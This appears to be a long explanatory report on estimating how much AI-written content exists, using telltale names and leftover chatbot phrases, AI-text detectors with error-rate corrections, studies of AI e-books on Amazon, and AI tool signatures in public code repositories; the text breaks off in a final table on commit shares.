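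A search of older texts can expose such cases, as the papers from 2017 and 2019 do here. Asking a chatbot whether it used the phrase would not have been enough, because a model can repeat an error it didn't start. Default names may also have human sources. Brzozowski and Chung cite a blog post by Guillaume Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 descriptions of science fiction books in a public dataset. Aris Thorne is still an AI artifact because models spread the name far beyond any such source.

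### Leftover chatbot sentences

Sentences that a chatbot addressed to its user leave much less doubt about their origin. One paper's introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic" (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2024). Other authors copied the words "Regenerate response", the label of a button that used to appear under ChatGPT's answers. By October 2023, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac had found "As an AI language model, I" in nine papers, according to Retraction Watch (2023).

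Few human authors would write a phrase like "as of my last knowledge update" about themselves, so false positives are rare once a reader excludes papers that quote such phrases to study or expose them. Without that check, the counts can mislead. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* found this phrase once in papers from 2020 and 136 times in papers from 2022, but could not filter out research about AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so either the databases misdated later papers or most of the 2022 matches had another cause.

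Leftover sentences also seem to expose only a tiny fraction of the papers that models helped to write. HKUST Library's *Papers with Evidence of AI Writing* reports about 100 papers found with Cabanac's search phrases. Science in Poland reports that Artur Strzelecki found 89 in the better-ranked journals of the Scopus database. For biomedicine alone, Kobak and colleagues' lower bound for AI use was about 200,000 papers in 2024. These figures cover different collections and years.

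That fraction may change over time. "Regenerate response" stopped being a useful marker when the button's label changed, and authors who have read about such mistakes can search their drafts for them. A falling count would therefore not be evidence that fewer people use models. The papers are more useful as confirmed cases for testing other methods, although a method that works on papers where a chatbot's greeting was left in may work less well on papers that were edited more carefully.

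## Running AI-text detectors over web pages and papers

Most model-written text contains no invented reference or leftover greeting, so researchers count it with detectors, which classify a text by its overall style. Detectors make too many mistakes to show whether a person or a model wrote a particular page. But researchers can measure how often a detector mislabels human text and how often it mislabels model text, then use those rates to correct the total for a large collection.

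### How a detector works

Two of the largest web studies used Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs. Pangram trained a small Llama model on human texts and on texts that AI models had written or edited. The detector scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and the researcher chooses the score above which a text is flagged. Another detector, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples. It uses two language models to measure whether a text is more predictable than its subject would suggest.

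A detector's accuracy depends on its false-positive rate (the share of human texts it flags) and its sensitivity (the share of AI texts it flags). Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 pages contain AI text, the sensitivity is 72.5% and the false-positive rate is 1.09%. The detector flags 725 of the AI pages and 98 of the human ones, 823 in total. Although it misclassifies 373 pages, anyone who knows both rates can calculate from the 823 flagged pages that about 1,000 contain AI text across the whole sample.

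A detector's error rates on other texts cannot settle whether a particular text was written with AI. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because, according to Visokay and colleagues, a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

### Correcting the flagged share

The flagged share of a collection has two parts:

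flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it for imperfect medical tests. It has the same form as the one-word mixture formula, with "the detector flags the text" in place of "the text contains the word".

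In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) flagged 1.09% of .com pages from early 2021 and 9.35% from early 2026. Because the 2021 pages predate ChatGPT, 1.09% can serve as the false-positive rate when correcting the 2026 figure. They did not correct for AI-generated text the detector missed, but Visokay and colleagues tested the same detector and found that it caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts from sources outside its training data, and 89.9% when the test included texts from the same source as its training data.

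| Assumed sensitivity | Calculation | Prevalence on .com pages, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 72.5% | (9.35 − 1.09) ÷ (72.5 − 1.09) | 11.6% |
| 89.9% | (9.35 − 1.09) ÷ (89.9 − 1.09) | 9.3% |

At the higher sensitivity, missed pages and false alarms nearly cancel out. The lower sensitivity is more realistic, because a detector does unusually well on text that resembles its training material. Both sensitivities are approximate, since the two studies used different cut-offs.

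A detector's false-positive rate has to be measured on the same kind of text as the collection being studied. Visokay and colleagues chose a cut-off at which the detector flagged 1% of human benchmark texts. At that cut-off, it flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them.

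### Pew's two headline figures

Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. They flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot, and 35% of the pages in that snapshot with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

Both figures are right, because the first is a share of all pages and the second covers only newer ones. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and these aren't a random sample. Blog posts and news articles tend to have dates, while product listings and company home pages often don't.

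A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the detector flagged 35% of all newer pages and 1% of older ones, newer pages would have to make up about 26% of the snapshot for the overall flagged share to be 10%. If they make up half of the snapshot instead, the detector flagged only about 19% of newer pages, counting both dated and undated ones.

AI text was also much less common outside commercial sites:

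| Domain | Flagged, early 2021 | Flagged, early 2026 | Pages sampled, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.83% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.41% | 0.76% | 669 |

The .gov figure for 2026 is based on five pages, too few to tell whether AI text on government sites has increased. Visokay and colleagues used a much larger sample and found that it had, reaching 5.8% of .gov pages by August 2026.

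To check the detector, the Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial model. The two models agreed on 96% of pages, mainly because both classed the great majority as human. The published agreement statistics imply that both models flagged a little under half of the pages that at least one flagged as AI. Still, the overall shares of pages they flagged were close. This is weak confirmation, because the same company made both models and the Pew researchers had chosen their cut-off, 0.2, to match the commercial model's results.

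Their word counts show why a detector can be more useful than a fixed list of marker words. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, typical AI words such as "delve" and "tapestry" rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 25.7 a year later, then stayed almost level, at 26.0 in early 2026. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%.

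### Graphite's estimate for new articles

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) gives a higher figure for a narrower kind of page. The firm sampled 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl that its own software classed as articles or listicles. Each page had article markup, at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. The firm averaged the results of three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. The share of new articles written mainly by AI reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, then levelled off at about half.

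Graphite measured false-positive rates of 1.4% to 1.8% on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. On articles it had generated with three recent models, the detectors missed 2% or less on average. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated share of AI articles in the first quarter of 2026 from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite did not test articles that a person had revised after a model drafted them. If the detectors catch only 80% of AI articles, the corrected share is 62%.

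Graphite suggests that the growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search. It has not tested this explanation, which favors its business as a search-marketing firm. Graphite released the detectors' results but not the articles' URLs, so outsiders cannot check how it chose the articles.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used the Internet Archive instead of Common Crawl and took one page from each site. They estimated that 35% of newly published websites contained AI text by mid-2025. The Pew researchers cite this as support for their own 35%, but the two studies measured different things:

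| Study | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English pages of any age | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues, mid-2025 | newly published English websites | 35% |
| Graphite, early 2026 | new English articles and listicles, mainly AI-written | 49.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | English pages of any age with at least 500 characters of main text | 32.8% |

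Pew's 10% is harder to reconcile with the 32.8% from Visokay and colleagues. Both studies used the same detector on English pages of any age from the same archive, a month apart. Correcting for detector errors could explain the whole gap only if the detector caught about 28% of AI pages, but its lowest sensitivity on English benchmarks outside its training data was 66%.

The choice of pages explains more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues left out about 42% of the archive's pages, mostly because they had too little text. Even if none of those pages contained AI text, including them would lower the 32.8% only to about 19%. Another part of the gap may come from how each team prepared the text. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text, whereas the Pew researchers used all the body text, which probably included menus and footers that dilute the signs of AI writing. Nobody has run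 both procedures on the same pages, so the share of the English web with AI text is much less certain than either study's margin of error suggests.

### Newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) ran the Pangram detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

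The researchers also examined 44,803 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The share containing AI text rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.6%, compared with 0.7% for news articles in the same papers. Regular columnists almost never used AI, and most of the writers who did were occasional contributors such as politicians and executives.

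Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022 as AI-generated. If it wrongly flags human-written newspaper articles at the same rate, about 170 of the 17,059 it flagged would be false alarms. That rate may not hold for a small paper's weather reports, which differ greatly from essays in national papers and which some publishers were already producing from templates. Some of the researchers belong to Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. They compared it with GPTZero, which gave the same label to 98% of a sample Pangram had classed as human and 78% of a sample it had classed as AI-generated.

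Even a correct classification can omit relevant information. Pangram classed one article as human-written, and the reporter may have written all of it except a quotation that the person quoted had apparently produced with AI. The researchers also searched 200 flagged articles for disclosures of AI use and found them in only seven.

### Biomedical papers

*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (January 2026) applied Pangram to the full text of papers from 13 journals, excluding the methods sections. Pangram flagged none of the 1,000 papers from 2021 used as a control. Of 5,077 papers from 2025, 12.4% had at least one passage that Pangram classed as AI-written.

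Even with no false alarms found in 1,000 papers, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, false alarms would account for 15 of the roughly 630 papers with a flagged passage, so they are unlikely to explain the overall result.

The estimate from word counts for biomedical papers in 2025 was 77%. The two figures may differ partly because the methods detect different amounts of editing. The word counts include papers in which a model changed a few sentences, but Pangram scores passages of several hundred words, so scattered changes may not push any passage over the cut-off. The 13 journals in She's sample also include some of the most selective in biology.

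He found flagged passages in 32% of papers from South Korean institutions, 26% from Chinese ones and 7.4% from American ones. He also looked up 18 other papers by six apparently all-AI papers' senior authors, and Pangram classed only two of the 18 as fully human. She takes this clustering as evidence that the detector is consistent. But a detector that mistakes a laboratory's natural style for AI writing would flag its other papers too. Running it on papers the same laboratories published in 2021 would be a better test.

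The choice of method also affects how fast AI use appears to grow. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied both Pangram and the mixture method to arXiv abstracts. For computer science papers other than reviews, Pangram's figure rose from 2.7% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2025, while the mixture estimate rose from 6.2% to 18.9%. Pangram raised no false alarms on papers from 2020 to 2022. The mixture method wrongly attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers from those years to models, so they applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to its results.

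### Texts that people and models wrote together

The correction formula assumes a single sensitivity, but a detector catches some kinds of AI involvement more often than others. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash either improve the prose of 306 abstracts from 2013–15 or write new abstracts from the articles. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the improved abstracts and 97.4% of the new ones, while GPTZero flagged 37.6% and 84.3%. Neither detector flagged any of the originals.

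They also ran the detectors on 336 unaltered abstracts from 2023–25. Putting the rates from the older abstracts into the formula gives two possible estimates from each detector:

| | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 2023–25 abstracts flagged | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Prevalence if models wrote the abstracts from the articles | 15.3% | 10.6% |
| Prevalence if models improved the authors' own abstracts | 23.1% | 23.7% |

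The two detectors' estimates almost coincide, at about 23%, if we assume that models improved the abstracts, but they disagree if we assume that models wrote them. This suggests that most of the AI use was editing, but the evidence is limited because the sample is small and the sensitivities come from one model and one set of prompts. The fields also differed widely, with Pangram flagging 26.6% of recent abstracts in theology and 2.1% in chemistry.

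Detectors differ even more on text that people and models wrote together. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72% of the fully AI-generated texts in one benchmark. On texts that recruited authors wrote with a model's help, Open Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars 34%.

Counting mixed texts as AI use can also raise the false-positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives for the label "AI". GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident judgements were counted as well.

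A detector score doesn't show what a model did to a text. *MixDetect* (2026) points out that light editing of a whole essay and heavy editing of one paragraph can produce the same overall score. Unlike the light editing, which leaves the author's argument in place, the heavy editing may have added a new one.

### Short texts, non-native writers and new models

Detectors need a minimum amount of text. Open Pangram requires at least 50 words, and Visokay and colleagues included only pages with about 80 words or more. Their figures therefore don't cover individual social media posts, comments or reviews. A page with a long comment thread would be included, but the detector scores it as one document, even if a model wrote only some of the comments.

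Whether longer texts produce fewer false positives depends on the detector. On English pages from before 2022, Binoculars flagged 6.9% of the shortest group and 1.3% of the longest. Open Pangram flagged 3.7% of the shortest and 5.9% of the longest. This is one reason Visokay and colleagues estimated error rates separately for pages of different lengths.

Early detectors often mistook second-language writing for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that they flagged more than half of a set of essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. When the researchers used ChatGPT to make the word choice in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of them. Many of these detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and learners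 tend to use common words, which are more predictable. The problem depends on the language, since *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech texts by non-native writers were on average less predictable than those by native writers.

Newer detectors may have a smaller bias, but a low overall false-positive rate does not show this. If 20 of She's 1,000 control papers came from South Korea, for example, a detector could flag none of them and still have a false-positive rate of 14% for Korean authors. To compare countries, a researcher needs a large enough control group from each.

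New models can lower a detector's sensitivity without anyone noticing. In one test, models rewrote a section removed from each of ten human-written papers. Pangram classified every section by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as fully AI-generated, but only seven of ten abstracts by GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were also very recent, so not every new model lowers sensitivity. If many authors switch to a new model before the developer updates the detector, the share of texts flagged can level off or fall while AI use keeps growing.

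Some users also disguise AI text. Karr and colleagues put their model-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram and GPTZero then flagged 4% or fewer of the rewritten abstracts. Corrections based on undisguised AI text cannot recover these cases.

Benchmarks can make a detector look better than it is. According to *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025), some still contain chatbot openings such as "Sure!", which make the AI texts too easy to recognise. File formats matter too, because software for reading scanned pages can insert symbols typical of AI text into human writing, as *SnapJudge* (2026) warns.

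### When the human reference texts contain AI writing

Researchers need human text to train a detector and to measure its false-positive rate. Text from before 2022 is safe to use but increasingly old, and newer text may already contain AI writing. For this reason, Karr and colleagues do not call Pangram's flags on 14.9% of recent abstracts false positives.

Suppose that 30% of a collection contains AI text, and that a researcher measures the false-positive rate on recent papers, assuming people wrote them all, when in fact 10% of them contain AI text too. With a sensitivity of 80% and a true false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 24.7% of the collection and 8.9% of the supposedly human papers. The formula then gives

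(24.7 − 8.9) ÷ (80 − 8.9) = 22%

instead of 30%. If both collections had the same prevalence, the estimate would be zero.

Contaminated training data could do similar damage, because a detector trained on AI text labelled as human would learn to classify such text as human. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* (2026) reports Fırat Mıhcı's argument that this creates a loop, in which disguised AI text enters journals and then becomes part of the standard for human writing. Mıhcı founded a company whose product makes AI text look human. His evidence, a rise in AI-associated words in 18,989 abstracts, is consistent with contaminated journals but does not show that contamination has made any detector less accurate.

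Using only old text avoids contamination, but if people have begun to write more like models, a detector will now flag more human text than it did in 2021. If the false-positive rate on .com pages had risen from 1.09% to 3%, the Pew estimate of 11.6% would fall to 9.1%. Visokay and colleagues allow for such changes in their statistical model, but they had to assume how large a change in sensitivity was likely, because a more sensitive detector and a web with more AI text would look the same in their web data.

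Researchers can also commission new human text. One collection used by Visokay and colleagues includes 95 essays and scientific texts that recruited authors wrote without AI. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about one of them, so measuring the rate accurately would require a much larger collection.

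## Counting AI books in shops and registries

Researchers can only run a detector on books they have found, and no complete list of new books exists. Every register and shop misses some self-published books, and most AI books are self-published.

### ISBNs, copyright registers and library catalogues

An ISBN identifies one edition of a book in one format. In the United States, the company Bowker issues ISBNs and publishes yearly totals. Authors don't need one to upload an e-book to Amazon, as Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, points out. Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), gives each e-book its own identifier. Bowker's totals therefore exclude these e-books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Self-published ISBNs hit 786,935 in 2016*.

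ISBN totals can also overstate the number of books, because the hardcover, paperback and e-book of one novel each need their own ISBN. If self-publishers issued an average of 1.5 formats per book one year and 2 the next, the total would rise by a third without any extra books. Bulk orders of ISBNs can also inflate a year's total. Bowker attributed a spike in 2019 to a large order from one self-publishing platform, according to Publishers Weekly's *Self-publishing is thriving, according to Bowker report* (2023).

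Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign of an AI boom in ISBNs, but their ISBN figures ended in 2024. In 2025, self-published titles with ISBNs rose 38.7% to 3.53 million, while traditionally published titles rose 6.6% to 642,242, according to Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026). Andrew Kovacs of Bowker suggested that new tools for writing, publishing and marketing contributed to the increase, as did the ease of issuing a book in several formats. The totals don't show how much each factor contributed. They also include 354,684 self-published books of games and activities, many of which probably contain little prose for a detector to classify.

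Copyright registers show even less. Reimers and Waldfogel report about 152,000 US registrations of non-dramatic literary works in 2020 and 156,000 in 2024. Self-publishers often don't register their books. Those who publish machine-written books have little reason to, because the US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive content.

Library catalogues list what libraries own or license, including some self-published novels. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* drew part of its sample from books borrowed through the library apps Libby and Hoopla. But a catalogue entry shows only that a library offers a book, and none of these studies counts the AI books in catalogues.

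### Ten million e-books

In July 2026 *The New York Times* described a study of 10 million books on Amazon. Kashmir Hill, a journalist at the newspaper, had found an AI-generated biography of herself there. Dzsubák (2026), in *Hatalmas botrány az Amazonon, nem tudott róla, mégis könyvet írtak az életéről*, retold the story and mentioned a fake biography of the murdered activist Charlie Kirk that had become a bestseller. In the passage FlowingData quoted, the number of new e-books rises from around 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025. Amazon told the newspaper that its own data showed less growth, but it declined to release any numbers.

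Reimers and Waldfogel counted 10 million book listings from 2020 to 2025. They collected ratings and sales ranks for a random sample of 331,360 of these books and checked 48,193 for AI text.

The researchers searched Amazon for each month's new English-language e-books in each of 30 categories and recorded how many results it reported. Amazon rounds totals above 10,000 to the nearest 10,000, so for the seven largest categories they added up the totals of 148 subcategories instead. Rounding errors are too small to produce a threefold increase in listings.

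Removed listings could explain part of the difference. A search finds only books that are still on sale, and books from 2022 have had more time to be removed. If a third of the 2022 books had been removed before the count and all the books from late 2025 remained, the true increase would be twofold. Books listed in several categories could also inflate the totals, but this would affect the growth only if the number of categories per book had changed. Amazon may also have compared different periods. The threefold increase is for the busiest months of late 2025, while the annual total rose 2.4-fold between 2022 and 2025.

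Separate sales records from a major publisher also point to rapid growth. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* uses them to track self-published fiction released since January 2023, and reports that this catalogue grew 38.3-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. Even constant output would have produced 13-fold growth, because the catalogue started empty and the period covers 13 quarters. The reported growth is 2.9 times that, so the average quarter added almost three times as many new books as the first.

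The annual figures show how differently Amazon listings and ISBNs behaved:

| Year | Self-published US titles with ISBNs | New e-books on Amazon | Share with detected AI text | New e-books without detected AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.46 million | 1.29 million | near 0% | about 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 2.64 million | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 2.55 million | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
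| 2025 | 3.53 million | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

From 2022 to 2024, Amazon releases rose 43% and self-published ISBNs only 4%.

### How the study identified AI books

Reimers and Waldfogel ran the Pangram detector on 1,000-word previews and counted a book as detected unless Pangram classified it as fully human. Only about 5% of the books mixed human and AI text. The detected share was close to zero among the 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022, which serve as a placebo test. It passed 60% during 2025, though the average for the year was lower.

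A preview covers only one part of a book. A novel with AI passages in later chapters would count as human, and a book with a machine-written introduction would count as AI even if a person wrote everything else. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* used Pangram on full texts instead. Besides the 20% of novels with substantial AI text, another 17.1% had AI text in up to a quarter of the passages analysed. Previews could easily miss many of these.

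Reimers and Waldfogel also checked their results against the growth in releases. If AI accounted for every book above the 2022 level, it would make up 58% of the 2025 total, close to the 53% they detected. They take such agreement as a sign that the detection is accurate, but this assumes that people still publish about as many books without AI as they did in 2022.

The results by genre suggest that this did not hold everywhere. Travel had the highest AI share of the 30 categories and the fastest growth, with 9.1 times as many releases in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022. Sports and outdoors grew 6.9-fold and self-help 5.3-fold. But romance, which the professors had expected to be most susceptible to AI, had the fourth-lowest AI share and still grew 3.1-fold, while business and money had the third-highest share and grew only 1.6-fold. Romance writers may have published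 more books without AI, or the detector may have missed their use of it. In business, authors who would have published anyway may have switched to AI.

### Removed books and private disclosures

Some AI books disappear soon after somebody reports them, so a count depends on when it is made. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 517 non-fiction children's books on Amazon that appeared to be wholly or partly AI-generated. The books had glaring errors on their covers and prolific authors with synthetic profile pictures. Indicator sent Amazon the list, and by the time it published its article, 198 of the books (38%) had gone.

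*Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) explains that when Amazon closes a KDP account, it removes all of the author's books from the shop, so a missing book is not necessarily an AI book.

Self-publishers must tell Amazon if a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations, even if they edited the material heavily afterwards. They do not have to disclose AI assistance with work they created themselves. Reimers and Waldfogel note that Amazon does not pass these disclosures on to customers, so researchers cannot use them to count AI books or test a detector.

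The disclosures may also be unreliable. The romance novelist Coral Hart has used AI to publish 370 books in 20 months, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that she advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI. Hart has published under 21 pen names, so a count of author names would include her 21 times.

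Surveys of authors measure a broader range of AI use than text detection does. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, most of them exclusively self-published, 45% said they used AI to assist with their work. Reimers and Waldfogel looked at authors who had published before 2023 and detected AI in only about 10% of their later books in eight narrow subcategories. Some of the gap may come from authors who use AI for research or marketing, which leaves no model-written text in the book.

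Users of Goodreads, a site for rating and reviewing books, have made many lists of supposed "AI slop". These lists are commentary, because they record readers' suspicions. They also cover only books that somebody noticed, and most AI books attract very few readers.

### Elara Voss and Elias Thorne as authors

Searching for default names can turn up machine-made books that a text detector would miss. In 2025 Read found 62 books on Amazon credited to an Elara Voss, a figure sometimes misquoted as a count of author names on Goodreads. The books included at least three poetry collections, a dozen word-search books, several romance novels, a travel guide to Kraków and a book recommending ivermectin for cancer. Read also found a blank diary under the name, which a detector could not classify because it has no text.

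The 62 books may not all come from one person. AbeBooks' *Elara Voss* describes a science-fiction novelist born in Vancouver who shares the credit for her novel with Nathaniel Haselton, while AbeBooks' *Elara M. Voss* describes a history writer based in the United Kingdom. Different people may have taken the same name from a chatbot, or one person may have invented several biographies. The name also doesn't show how much of a book a model wrote, since somebody could use it as a pen name for their own work.

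Read estimated that hundreds more books on Amazon and other self-publishing platforms had a character called Elara Voss. Characters are harder to count than authors because many listings name the author but not the characters. Both figures come from one moment in 2025, so they cannot show how fast the name was spreading.

The first name Elara is a weaker marker on its own, because it was becoming more popular before ChatGPT. Laura Wattenberg, who writes about baby names at Namerology, made it her Name of the Year for 2025 because it was so common in AI output, and VICE's *This is the perfect baby name, according to AI* quotes her calling it "extremely rare" in the human world. Nameberry's *Elara* shows 32 US births in 2015, 175 in 2018, 177 in 2022 and 208 in 2024. In 2025 it was the 942nd most popular girls' name. The recent rise could come from parents adopting the name from AI output or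 from the earlier trend continuing. A novelist could likewise have chosen Elara without any influence from a model.

May found four Kindle books under the name Elias Thorne, including a cancer handbook and a thriller, and concluded that no human writes books so different from one another. The range of subjects is suspicious, but several people could have used the name, and May did not test the texts.

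### Why a book can rank 18th and hardly sell

A sales rank shows a book's position relative to other books, not how many copies it sold. In a small category, a book can rank high with very few sales. The cancer handbook ranked 18th in Oncology Nursing, 32nd in Leukemia and 51st in Lymphatic Cancer, even though roughly 2.7 million books ranked ahead of it overall.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* excluded e-books that had never ranked better than 1.5 million because such books had practically no sales. The handbook's rank was much worse than that when May looked it up. The comparison is rough, since his figure is from Amazon's ranking for books in general and the cut-off applies to e-books. The handbook may also have ranked better earlier.

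Ranks also change quickly because they give more weight to recent sales. Reimers and Waldfogel found that 38% of the 2023–2025 books in their AI detection sample had no rank in April 2026 because they had not sold recently. In their full sample, about a fifth of the books without a rank had ratings, so people had presumably read at least some of them.

### Ratings, sales and readers

Reimers and Waldfogel therefore used the number of ratings as their main measure of readership. AI books averaged 6 ratings and human books 83, but the human group included books from 2020 to 2022, which had had longer to collect them. After adjusting for age, category and month of publication, they found that AI books received 61% fewer ratings. AI books also had a lower average score, at 4.22 stars compared with 4.46 for human books. Just over a third of the gap in the number of ratings remained when they compared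 books by the same author, so most of the gap reflects which authors use AI.

To test this measure, they compared ratings with estimated sales for e-books tracked between 2017 and 2022. The correlation was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months, so ratings are a moderately good guide to sales. But the test covered only books that had at some point been among the top few hundred thousand in daily sales, and all of its data predates ChatGPT. It is weak evidence about AI books that hardly sell or books with fake reviews. Indicator found fake reviews on many of the children's books. The cancer handbook had a 4.4-star rating and 55 reviews, far more than the number of ratings the average AI book has. Those reviews could have come from earlier buyers or from people who never read the book.

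A book's review count also includes complaints about AI. In one such review, quoted by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a customer criticised Amazon for selling "AI slop" without informing buyers.

Sales data are better evidence of readership. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* uses a panel of about 500,000 e-books that account for roughly 95% of daily copies sold. It reports that a novel with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as one with none. Such books still rose from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026, and the highest-earning one sold 80,431 copies in a year.

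Americans bought 762.4 million printed books in 2025, only 0.3% more than in 2024, according to Publishers Weekly figures cited by the blog RA for All (2026). The number of new titles with ISBNs rose 32.5% in the same year. Most of the extra titles therefore either sold very few printed copies or took sales from other books, but these figures don't include e-book sales.

Even a sale doesn't show that anyone read the book, and people can read e-books without buying them, by borrowing from a library or through Amazon's subscription service, Kindle Unlimited. Records of loans and of how far people read would come closer to measuring readership. Neither study of Amazon books had data on how much of a book people read.

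## Tracing model-written code in public repositories

Model-written code can be easier to trace than model-written books because some AI tools add their names to the changes they make. Programmers usually keep a project's files in a repository, which also records who made each saved change, or commit. Many repositories on the hosting site GitHub are public, so researchers can search these records for the names of AI tools.

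Most of the tools that sign are coding agents, in which a model reads files, edits code and runs tests until it judges the task finished. Older tools that suggest the next few lines as a programmer types leave no record in the repository, and neither does pasting code from a chatbot.

### The traces that coding tools leave

| Trace | Who leaves it by default | Who can remove it | Likely error in the count |
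|---|---|---|---|
| Signature in the commit message | Claude Code, Replit | the user, or a maintainer who combines commits | too low |
| Account belonging to the agent | Devin, GitHub's Copilot agent | a user who commits the agent's work personally | too low |
| Configuration file for an agent | nobody, since users or agents create it as needed | anyone who can edit the project | either way |
| Style of the code | every tool, to some degree | anyone who rewrites the code | either way |

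Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, credits itself with a "Co-authored-by" line at the end of the commit message. Users can switch this off in a settings file. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers instead wrote extensive instructions telling the agent not to add the line.

OpenAI's Codex doesn't sign its commits, but it usually submits its work as a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) from a branch whose name begins with "codex/". Users can change that prefix. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that Cursor, another coding tool, signed almost none of its commits before February 2026. The later rise in its signed commits is therefore not evidence that more people had begun to use it.

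Maintainers can also remove signatures without meaning to. When they accept a pull request, they may "squash" its commits into one, and the signatures on the original commits can disappear.

Searching for commits made from agents' own accounts produces very few false matches but misses most of the agents' activity. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories. They checked 184 account matches by hand, and all were correct. But of the 850,157 Claude Code commits they found in the October 2025 version of the archive, only 28,154 (3.3%) listed Anthropic's email address as the author's. They found the others through signatures in the commit messages.

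Searching for agents' names is riskier. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a search for "claude", "cursor" or "copilot" anywhere in the author and co-author details, which would also match people called Claude. Khosravani and Mockus checked 16 commits they had found through the author name Claude, and only four came from the agent.

Configuration files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which contain instructions for agents, show that somebody prepared a project for an agent, but not that the agent wrote any of the code. Khosravani and Mockus found 21,078 projects with Claude files, and 63.6% of them also had signed Claude commits. In the rest, the developers may have stopped using the tool or switched off its signature. Other developers keep these files out of the repository by adding them to a list of files to ignore. Such a list was the only file evidence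 of an agent in 2,606 of the projects that Robbes and colleagues examined.

### Shares of commits, pull requests and projects

The share of work that carries an AI mark depends heavily on what is counted. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) puts it at about 5% of all public commits on GitHub in March 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports higher shares for pull requests, averaged over repositories with more weight for those that have more regular contributors. The share is highest for projects, because a project counts if it has just one signed commit or configuration file.

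| Source | Period | Denominator | Share with an AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Focus | a week in March 2026 | public commits on GitHub | about 5% |
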